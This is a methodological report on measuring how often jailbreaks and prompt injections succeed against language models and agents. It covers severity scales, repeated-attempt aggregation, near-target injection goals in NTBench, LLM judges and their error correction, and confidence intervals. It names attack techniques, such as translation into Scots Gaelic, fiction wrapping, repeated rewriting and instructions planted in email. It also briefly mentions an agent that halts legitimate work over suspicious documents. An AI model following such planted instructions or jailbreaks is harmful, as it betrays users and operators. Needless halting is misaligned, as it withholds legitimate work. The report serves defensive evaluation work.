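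Testing whether a jailbreak is universal requires a threshold. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,500 attacks on each of four models produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks combined only publicly documented techniques, so the zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks that use other methods. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so they may not describe the safeguards that the Amazon researchers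 faced.

A universal jailbreak is usually worse than a narrow one, partly because an attack often takes several steps and a broad method is more likely to help with all of them. But a narrow jailbreak can be very serious if its one result is harmful enough, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's label "narrow" is right for "Fix this code" in that the prompt covers only one kind of task. But a user can type it about any program, so the label gives little indication of the number of possible targets.

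### A scale for severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute was harder to settle because the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also opened a bug bounty programme for jailbreaks of the model. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The last column below applies the axes to the Amazon technique, based on public descriptions.

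| Axis | Low score | High score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison holds |
| Breadth of that gain | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Mixed: a simple request, then several manual steps |
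| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public, or very easy to find | High once the press had printed the wording |

How often a jailbreak works affects its rating mainly through ease of weaponization, where a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever the other three axes would have added, even if it works every time. The Amazon technique is CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. Someone who suspects that it would also have found difficult flaws would give it a higher capability gain, and the other axes would then count. Settling this disagreement over capability gain would require the missing test on harder code.

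For other jailbreaks, the sum sets the minimum level. Assessors may not lower it, but they may raise it, for instance if a narrow and unreliable method has produced one critical exploit, or if no fix is likely soon.

The baseline, meaning what other tools can already do, also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

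An earlier score from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak from 0 to 10 by how many companies and models it affects, how many subjects it covers and how dangerous the output is. Unlike Anthropic's scale, it doesn't account for what an attacker could get without the jailbreak. A method that extracts the same dangerous answer from five companies' models would score well, even though it would get zero on Anthropic's scale if a sixth model gave the answer freely.

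Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that puts its own most damaging incident at the lowest level, and Techzine describes the company as trying to write the industry's rules. But the idea of measuring against a baseline predates the incident, and other companies have since accepted a version of it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to it.

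The forum's framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Capability gain also limits the final rating, which runs from low to critical. To get the highest scope score, a jailbreak must work for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. "Fix this code" would probably not meet that requirement. The forum adds that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, but should be handled through ordinary security procedures. The forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it until then.

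Both scales measure how much a bypass adds to the danger that already exists, so a score can fall because that danger has grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the freely downloadable GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos. The figures come from Anthropic, a competitor, but the article says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found the two models' abilities similar. A jailbreak that released all of Fable 5's hacking ability would have given attackers something new in June. By the autumn, it would have scored lower on capability gain, even though the attacks it made possible were just as harmful.

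## Defining the rate to be measured

Anthropic's exploit counts make GLM-5.3 and Mythos look about equally good at attacking Chrome. The counts are good evidence of that only if both models worked on the same flaws with the same tools and the testers judged both by the same standard. When two attack success rates differ, one system may be weaker, or the testers may have measured two different things. A 2025 NeurIPS paper by Chouldechova and colleagues sets out conditions under which such a comparison makes sense.

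### The probability behind a rate

In their account, a measured rate estimates a probability that nobody can observe directly. Testers define that probability by choosing three things. The success criterion determines which behaviour counts as a success. The distribution of goals describes what attackers try to obtain and how often they try for each thing. The attack conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, access and resources, and the target system's settings.

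In the invented example, an email assistant forwarded an invoice in one of 400 runs. The tester might want to know how likely a company document is to reach an outside address (the criterion) when an outsider tries to steal the documents that thieves usually want (the goals) by sending one email to an assistant with default settings (the conditions). The test only approximates this, because it uses a script that checks the outbox to judge whether a document got out, and it uses a single invoice to represent every document worth stealing. A million more runs with the same invoice would give a very precise rate for that invoice but wouldn't show how often the assistant would forward other documents, such as the payroll file.

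Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that does not show that the new drug is better. A larger trial would not help, because it would still compare survival over different periods.

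The other requirement is measurement validity, meaning that each test accurately measures the probability the testers care about. A test falls short if its goals are not the kind the testers had in mind, or if the judge doesn't follow the success criterion, especially if it makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's. A precise measurement can still be invalid. For example, a tester could define failure as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure its rate perfectly without learning anything about safety.

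Giving two systems the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. If one developer has trained its system on the test's questions, that system's score no longer shows how it handles new ones. Sometimes a fair comparison needs different tests. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French requires one definition of toxic speech but separate questions for each language.

### From attempts to a percentage

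Testers also have to turn many successes and failures into one percentage, a step called aggregation. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study's own attack, which varies the settings that control how the model picks words, scored 89%. The other, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, scored 31%.

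Llama 2 is much too old for its results to apply to current systems, but the case shows how aggregation can decide a result. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. For the rival attack, they ran 500 rounds of search and then generated one response. Their 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts worked, while the rival's 31% is the share for which a single attempt worked. Either figure could be useful by itself, but comparing them does not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test: trying 392 of the 500 strings from the rival's search and counting a request as a success if any of them worked.

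A short calculation shows how large an advantage 392 attempts can be. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds, so the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so:

**Success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

With p at 1% and k at 392, the result is 98%. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 therefore looks almost perfect when the tester counts the goal as reached if any of the 392 attempts succeeds. If the email assistant's true failure rate is 0.25%, someone who sends the hidden line 400 times has about a 63% chance of getting the invoice.

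The formula holds only if p stays the same and attempts are independent. A model set to pick the most likely word every time gives nearly the same answer to a repeated request, so repeating it barely helps the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the provider closes an attacker's account after ten attempts, the success rate within 50 attempts does not apply to that attacker.

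### Plain repetition as a baseline

Since repetition alone can raise a success rate so much, a jailbreak tested over many attempts should have to beat a plain request repeated equally often. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% on this model, and many others scored below 60%.

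This does not prove that the jailbreaks were useless. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so their 83% is not strictly comparable with the 88%. They also set the temperature to 2.0, which makes a model's word choice unusually random.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests. None succeeded when tried once. Within 100 attempts, 50% succeeded according to the strictest of three judges, and 80% and 100% according to the other two. The researchers also read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

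The formula shows that a result of zero on one attempt is consistent with 50% within 100. If every request had a 0.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about half would succeed within 100 attempts, but testing each of the 50 requests once would still produce no successes about 70% of the time. A rate of 0% from single attempts is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand a persistent attacker.

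Whether to measure failure over one attempt or 392 depends on who is making the attempts. A single-attempt figure suits a curious user who asks once and gives up, while a figure for hundreds of attempts suits a criminal who can automate them with a script.

### Several versions of one attack

Most attacks come in versions that differ in wording or in the number of rounds of conversation, and testers also have to combine the results from these versions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried nine versions of one jailbreak on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. The versions succeeded on 39.7% of requests on average, and the best one on 69%. At least one version worked for 88% of requests.

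All three figures are correct. A developer who wants to know what share of requests is exposed needs the 88%. The 39.7% is the success rate for an attacker who picks a version blindly, and the 69% is the rate for one who already knows which version is best. Papers don't always make clear which of these rates they report. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, one research team used the label "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one version reaches, and another used it for the score of the best single version. On Mistral-7B, "Top-1" could therefore mean 88% or 69%.

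The best version's score probably also overstates its performance if the testers chose that version using the same requests on which they report results. Some of its lead may be luck with those requests. Testing that version on new requests would show how much of the lead remains.

Changing the number of attempts and the structure of an attack can reverse which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, another older open model. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a science-fiction story. When the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses and the story attack one, the rewriting attack succeeded more often, 64% to 32%. When each was allowed up to five, the story attack succeeded more often, 66% to 16%. In the second comparison, the rewriting attack also ran one search instead of five separate ones, so the number of responses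 may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Why the same average can hide different risks

The formula applies to one goal with one value of p. A test usually covers many goals, and some are much easier to reach than others. Suppose attacks on each of two systems succeed in 2% of attempts on average. In the uniform system, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, whatever the goal. In the all-or-nothing system, attacks always succeed for 2% of goals and never for the rest. The table also includes a system between these extremes.

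| How the goals vary | Average success per attempt | Goals reached within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| One goal in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 2% | 10% |
| 2% of goals always fall, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per goal could not distinguish these systems. The uniform system will eventually fail against almost anyone who keeps trying. The all-or-nothing system fails on the first attempt, but only for attackers who pursue one of the weak goals. Which system is worse depends on what those goals are. If they include the most dangerous requests in the test, a 2% failure rate is not reassuring.

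64% is also the highest overall success rate that 50 attempts can reach if the attempts are independent and the average success rate per attempt is 2%. The total is highest when all goals are equally difficult, because a higher chance per attempt adds little for a goal that is already almost certain to be achieved and more for one that rarely is. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit. The true figure could be far lower, and finding it requires repeated attempts at each goal.

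This also explains why, in experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, success within 49 attempts rose with temperature even where the average success rate on one attempt barely changed. With very little randomness, a request tends to succeed every time or never, as in the all-or-nothing system. More randomness made many requests that had often worked less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. If one request's chance of success drops from 60% to 55% and another's rises from 0% to 5%, the average on a single attempt stays the same. Over 49 attempts, the first request still almost certainly succeeds, while the second's chance rises from 0% to 92%.

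Some attacks work more evenly across goals than others, so which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. The one that makes simple random changes to the text of a request was less successful than the other with one attempt but more successful with 15.

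Feng and colleagues also use the spread of difficulty to predict success within 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per goal. This prediction depends heavily on the goals that attacks rarely achieved during the test, which testers know least about. Feng and colleagues assume that difficulty follows a beta distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fits a different distribution to data from five small open models, with fewer goals that are almost impossible to reach. If Biroli is right, predictions from the beta distribution may be too low for very large numbers of attempts. Neither distribution can replace direct measurement when a goal matters a great deal.

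### Choosing the goals

A test can also give a misleading rate if it includes requests that a model is allowed to answer. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. They could find no reasonable reading of the policies that would forbid answering these two requests.

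They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one request and clearly been allowed for two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, without giving enough detail for it to do the work. Chu and colleagues had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. But a model that answered only the two permitted requests would have a jailbreak success rate of 20% without violating the policy.

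The 83% success rate for plain repetition came from the same 160 requests, so some of those successes may also have been harmless answers. This makes the figure weaker evidence about Llama 2's safety, but it matters less for the comparison with the jailbreaks, which were scored on the same requests.

Comparisons between topics have a related problem. If a model gives more forbidden answers about adult content than about crime, the test's developers may have written easier requests about adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if the requests come from what people ask a deployed system, since the difference then reflects how the system is used. If a researcher made up the requests, the difference may reflect only the researcher's choice of requests.

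In a prompt injection test, the goals are what the planted instructions try to make the system do. Many tests use goals unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password while the user is arranging a payment. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that a model might reject such goals because they are so out of place, yet accept an instruction that slightly alters the user's task. They built the Near-Target Benchmark (NTBench) to test this.

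Part of it uses AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. In one task, the user asks the agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol across all AgentDojo tasks and illustrates each kind of goal with an example from the payment task.

| What the attacker wants | Example | Success on one attempt | Success within three attempts |
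|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated action | Change the user's password | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| An incorrect version of the task | Schedule the payment a day late | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| A harmful version of the task | Pay 51 instead of 50 | 2.1% | 5.7% |

Moving the goal of the planted instructions close to the user's task raised the rate at which this model followed them on one attempt from 0.8% to 13.7%. Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that the model almost never follows planted instructions. Gong and colleagues did not tailor the instructions to the model. They fixed them all in advance and used the same ones for every model.

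However, the increase is much smaller for harmful goals, and a payment made a day late is usually less serious than a stolen account. An attacker who wants the password gains nothing from an agent's willingness to change a date, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their approach helps an attacker with a fixed aim. The gap could also come partly from how the test checked for success. For unrelated actions, it checked whether the simulated environment had changed as the attacker wanted, but for most goals close to the task, it checked whether the agent had issued the right command.

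The rates also come from running GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning turned off and no added defences. The test counted only planted instructions that the agent encountered. Including the ones it never reached would have lowered the rates without making the model any safer.

The choice of attack goals can also change which model looks safer. In another part of NTBench, models answered questions about documents, summarised them or completed code. Within three attempts, goals unrelated to the task succeeded 0.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% against Claude Opus 5, while goals that called for an incorrect version of the task succeeded 33.0% of the time against Sol and 19.2% against Opus 5. A company choosing between the models would need to decide whether it worries more about unrelated additions to its summaries or about wrong facts in them.

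### What to fix before testing starts

Testers who decide the number of attempts or the method of aggregation after seeing the results can easily choose the version that suits them, even unintentionally. Mistakes are also hard to correct later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They ran new experiments because the saved data from earlier ones were not detailed enough to reanalyse. If testers save the outcome of every attempt, others can recalculate the rate under a different definition.

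The table lists what a definition should specify, with possible choices for a company that wants to test two versions of the invented email assistant.

| Item | Possible choice for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| The claim that the rate should support | The new version leaks fewer confidential documents than the old one |
| Success criterion, including borderline cases | The contents of a document reach an outside address; sending only its title does not count |
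| Goals, their source and a check that each belongs | 100 documents of several kinds, all of which two employees independently consider confidential |
| Target system | Both versions with default settings, the same tools and all filters on |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | An outsider who knows the company's email address and cannot see the assistant's settings |
| Versions of the attack and how testers developed them | Five fixed messages, developed on documents that are not in the test |
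| Attempts per goal and the rule for stopping | 50 attempts per document, ten with each message, with a reset after each; testers complete all 50 even after a success |
| Aggregation | The share of all attempts that succeed, and the share of documents leaked at least once in 50 attempts |
| Baseline | The same tasks, repeated equally often, with no planted message in the inbox |
| Exclusions | Testers count runs in which the assistant never opened the message, but report them separately |

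## Counting successes and stating the uncertainty

Once a company has defined its test of the email assistant, it can run the attacks and count the successes. The judge may misclassify some results, and a limited number of attempts may give an unusually high or low success rate by chance. Testers can estimate the size of both errors, but many published rates include neither estimate.

### Who or what decides

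The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check the answer against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help with that". *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a phrase on the list. Anyone can repeat this check and get the same result, but it also counts gibberish, changes of subject and refusals worded differently from the list as successes.

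Some studies used toxicity classifiers, which don't measure whether the model gave the information requested. A model can insult the user without giving that information, or politely explain how to commit a crime.

Studies increasingly use a language model to compare the answer with the request. This judge may give a single verdict, score the answer on several criteria, or split the request into smaller questions and check each one.

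Researchers usually check the other methods against human graders. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. In one of the datasets Mu used, three people labelled each answer, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

An agent's actions leave traces that a program can check. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, checks whether the agent in each completed run did what the attacker wanted and whether it finished the user's task. The second check would identify an agent that has an attack success rate of zero but is of little use because it stops work whenever a document looks suspicious. A program can still miss a successful attack. For example, a script that searches only the outbox would not find an invoice that the assistant shared through a public link.

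### Jailbreaks that gave useless answers

An older study shows how much the choice of judge can matter. A 2023 paper had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the attack and read the answers in full. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and the bomb answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

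Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a judge that gives credit only for useful answers. A refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, then averages the two ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared automated scoring with human ratings of 1,361 answers that four models had given to 17 jailbreaks. Five paid raters scored each answer, and the median score was used. The budget was $2,500, or about $1.80 per answer. On a 0 to 1 scale, checking for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT, the paper's own automated grader, overstated it by 0.01. Checking for refusal phrases also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who relied on it would often have picked a poor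 attack as the best.

The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that refusals would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also did worse on harmless multiple-choice questions when the researchers applied those jailbreaks to them.

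This doesn't mean the models were safe. An attacker who used the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models with safety training. A high score doesn't prove uplift either, because the researchers deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

### What later audits found

Mu gave six judges the same answers and compared their verdicts with human labels. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions, did best, matching the human labels on 92.3% of one set of 400 answers and 95.2% of another set of 330. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, and HarmBench, a classifier trained for this purpose, came third. The JADES team built the set of 400, which might have favoured their judge, but JADES did best on the other set too.

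A judge can have high accuracy and still be poor at identifying successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, agreed with human labels on 85.5% of the 330 answers. But people had labelled only 73 of these as successes, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with them on 78%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge accepted 85 answers, more than a third of them (30) wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These mistakes partly cancelled out, so the success rate it measured, 26%, was fairly close to the 22% based on human labels.

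Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reached a much harsher conclusion in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models and found that four common judges did only slightly better than chance.

People labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left the difficult cases. That explains part of the difference from Mu's results. The finding is a good reason to distrust a judge's verdicts on flagged answers, but it does not mean that half of all verdicts are wrong. It is also unclear how often StrongREJECT was right, because the paper says its 1,437 harmful answers are 78% of the total, although they would be 22%.

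Schwinn and colleagues counted a willing answer as harmful even if its content was wrong, such as malicious code that would not run. This standard counts more attacks as successes than StrongREJECT's definition does, but they still found many false successes.

Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, and an attack makes 500 attempts at a goal, all of which fail. If the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 99% chance that it accepts at least one of the attempts, and the goal counts as reached. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false successes.

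They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a yes-or-no judge works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

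Let t be the true success rate. A share t of all attempts succeeds, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share, 1 − t, fails, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate that the tester sees:

**Observed rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)**

Solving for t gives the correction:

**t = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. It applies the correction to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for judges that mark attacks as successful or unsuccessful.

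Suppose the measured attack success rate is 8%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The true attack success rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. The table shows what happens in 1,000 attempts.

| | Counted as success | Counted as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Real failures | 48 | 917 | 965 |
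| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge labels about 95% of these attempts correctly, but 48 of the 80 it labels as successes actually failed. Failed attempts far outnumber successful ones, so even a small error rate on them produces many false successes. With this judge, even a system that resisted every attempt would have a measured success rate of 5%.

This judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is higher, so it would make a very weak system look stronger than it is and a strong one look weaker.

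To use the correction, a tester needs people to label some of the results. Suppose they label 200 failures and 100 successes, and the judge makes ten mistakes in each group. This gives the FPR of 0.05 and the TPR of 0.90 used above, but both are estimates from small samples. Lee and colleagues provide a formula that accounts for this uncertainty. For 1,000 attempts with an observed success rate of 8%, it gives a range of 0% to about 7% for the true rate, so the data do not rule out a true rate of zero.

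Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 labelled failures. The range would still include zero even with unlimited further attempts. When the true rate is low, human graders should therefore spend most of their time on failures, because the judge's mistakes on them distort the estimate most.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is very poor. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning and advises researchers to publish the judge's error rates and the uncertainty in them.

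### When the errors differ between systems

A judge's mistakes distort comparisons more when they affect systems unequally, as they often do. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The same judge is 80% accurate on both, but its estimated success rate averages 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

This can happen because the same accuracy can come from different kinds of mistakes. It happens, for example, if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the other. The measured success rates would then differ by 14 points even though the two systems are equally vulnerable.

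Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Judge errors can skew comparisons between attacks as well as between models. An attack that adds strings of nonsense to a request may produce garbled answers more often than other attacks, and some judges count these as successes.

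Testers should measure the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack, and use them to correct the corresponding success rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* accepts a shared set of error rates only if researchers can justify it, and warns that even a small bias left after correction can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied systems.

### Randomness between runs

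Repeating a test exactly may still give a different rate, because the attack, the target system and the judge can all involve random choices. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (May 2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, studied how much this matters by running four automated jailbreaks against five open models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. They ran each attack with five random seeds, which are starting points for the random choices, and had the judge assess each jailbreak up to ten times.

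Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model answers it, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The judge's temperature had the largest effect. At zero, the judge repeated its verdict every time, so requiring ten verdicts changed nothing. At 1.0, its verdicts varied, which under the ten-verdict rule reduced the success rate of Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, from 86% to 32%. Changing the target model's temperature changed success rates by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Changing the seed usually changed them by up to 20 points, but by 50 in the extreme case.

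Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates, but the drop under the ten-verdict rule doesn't prove this by itself. A judge that correctly flags a harmful answer nine times out of ten has only a 35% chance of flagging it ten times in a row. The rule is useful for measuring how consistently a jailbreak passes the judge, but it can exclude real successes. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts consistent, though not necessarily correct.

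The exact sizes of these effects are also uncertain, because the paper mentions a test set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. It still seems clear that a report should state the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts required, since both can change the result substantially.

A temperature of zero does not always remove randomness from commercial models. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time.

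### Confidence intervals and zero counts

Even with a perfect judge, chance affects which attempts succeed, and a confidence interval shows how much this could change the measured rate. Testers calculate a 95% interval using a method whose intervals would include the true rate in about 95% of many repeated tests.

If 8 of 100 independent attempts succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. If 80 of 1,000 succeed, the rate is still 8%, but the interval narrows to between 6.5% and 9.8%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many attempts.

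These figures use the Wilson method, which Monteuuis and colleagues also use because it works for rates near 0% or 100%. A simpler textbook formula adds and subtracts a margin of error, but that margin is zero when no attempt succeeds, so a tester using it would report complete certainty that the attack never works.

When no attempt succeeds, an upper limit on the true success rate is easy to calculate. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, since a higher rate would make n failures even less likely. That value is roughly 3 divided by n, so this is called the rule of three. The limit is about 1% for 300 attempts with no successes and about 10% for 30.

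The rule also assumes that the judge misses no successes. If the judge catches only 80% of successes, the limit for 300 attempts rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Perfect attack scores need the same caution. In January 2025, Cisco tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with 50 harmful prompts, and all 50 reportedly succeeded. It is easy to read the resulting 100% as meaning that the model would never refuse. If the true rate were 93%, however, 50 successes in a row would still happen about 2.7% of the time. The exact 95% interval runs from about 93% to 100%. (It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end.)

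A true rate of 93% would still be very bad, so the uncertainty hardly changes the conclusion about R1. But the lower limit applies only to prompts like the ones Cisco used.

### Repeated attempts on the same goal

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. A tester can make 300 attempts by trying 300 goals once each or 30 goals ten times each, and the second design usually gives less information about goals in general. If an assistant refuses to leak the payroll file nine times, it will probably refuse the tenth time too.

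In the extreme case where every attempt at a given goal has the same outcome, ten attempts reveal no more than one, so 300 failed attempts on 30 goals count as only 30. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 10% on the success rate, rather than the 1% it would give if all 300 attempts were treated as independent.

Most tests fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of attempts per goal, and r measures how alike the results for one goal are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.5 in this example, the 300 attempts count as about 55 independent attempts, and the upper limit is roughly 5%. A test with no successes gives no way to estimate r, so the cautious choice is to count goals rather than attempts.

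In their appendix, Monteuuis and colleagues calculate intervals as if 1,000 prompts, each run with five seeds, gave 5,000 independent results. If the five results for a prompt always agreed, the published intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be.

Testers still need to attempt each goal repeatedly to measure success within k attempts, but they should not count each attempt as a new goal.

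### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Successful attacks can also be less independent than they look. Developers often protect an agent by training it on attacks that have worked. He and colleagues tested whether more attacks give better protection, using PISmith and RL-Hammer, two programs that learn to write prompt injections. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

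The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies in 40 other tasks. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

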